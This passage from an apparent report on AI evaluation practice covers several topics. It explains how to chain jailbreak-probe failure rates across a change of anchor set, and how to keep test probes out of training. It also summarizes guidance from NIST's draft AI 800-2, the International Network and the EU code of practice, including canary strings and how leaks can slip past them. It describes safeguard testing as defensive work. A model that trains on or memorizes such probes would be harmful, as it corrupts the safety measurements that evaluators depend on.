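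| Weak reference model | 30.0% | 33.5% | +3.5 |

The order is the same on both anchors and the shifts are similar, so the team can join the two series. If the next release has a rate of 5.5% on the new anchor, that corresponds to roughly 2.25% on the old one.

The link is only rough, though. If the two anchors are independent samples of 400 probes each, the shift for release 1.3 has a 95% margin of error of about 2.9 points either way. An apparent improvement of one or two points across the change of anchor could come from the conversion alone, so a chart of the results should mark where the anchor changed, and the team should keep the original rates.

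The overlap nearly doubles the number of probe runs. Testing four releases on 600 probes each takes 2,400 runs. The previous releases add 600 and the change of anchor adds 1,600, for a total of 4,600. A team that can't do that many runs could include fewer systems in the overlap, but it would then be harder to tell a uniform shift from a change that affects only some products.

The schedule works only if developers don't train on the anchor, so they need other probes to investigate failures and test repairs. The International Network gives similar advice for tests of ability, where evaluators often adjust their prompts to get a model's best performance. It suggests using a handful of items for first experiments, 70% to 80% for adjustments, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final result. No item should appear in more than one group.

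### What official guidance asks for

NIST doesn't seem to have finalized AI 800-2, its draft guidance on automated benchmarks. It released the draft for comment on 30 January 2026 and accepted responses until 31 March. The guidance is voluntary and focuses on language models and agents. According to the Princeton comment, the draft advises evaluators to design tests that allow meaningful comparisons, track results over time, look for bugs and share the details of their methods. The Princeton researchers want the final version to warn that benchmark errors can distort measures of reliability even more than measures of accuracy.

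DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), an article in French, reports that the draft recommends canary strings to detect leakage. These are unique sequences of characters that a test's makers put in its files. A model that can reproduce the sequence has probably trained on those files. The method can miss leaks, because someone may copy only the prompts into a training set and leave out the canary.

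The International Network's guidance advises evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible, and says that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination. Evaluators who use someone else's private test can't easily inspect its items unless the owner grants access. For comparisons, the Network says evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders, but may adapt the prompts to each model to measure the most it can do. The guidance doesn't cover tests of safeguards, so it gives no schedule for replacing old jailbreaks.

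Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network, the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results also hold in real use. Pinned components and complete records would help a company show that its results are reproducible, but they wouldn't help with external validity if the probes were stale or the model had trained on them.
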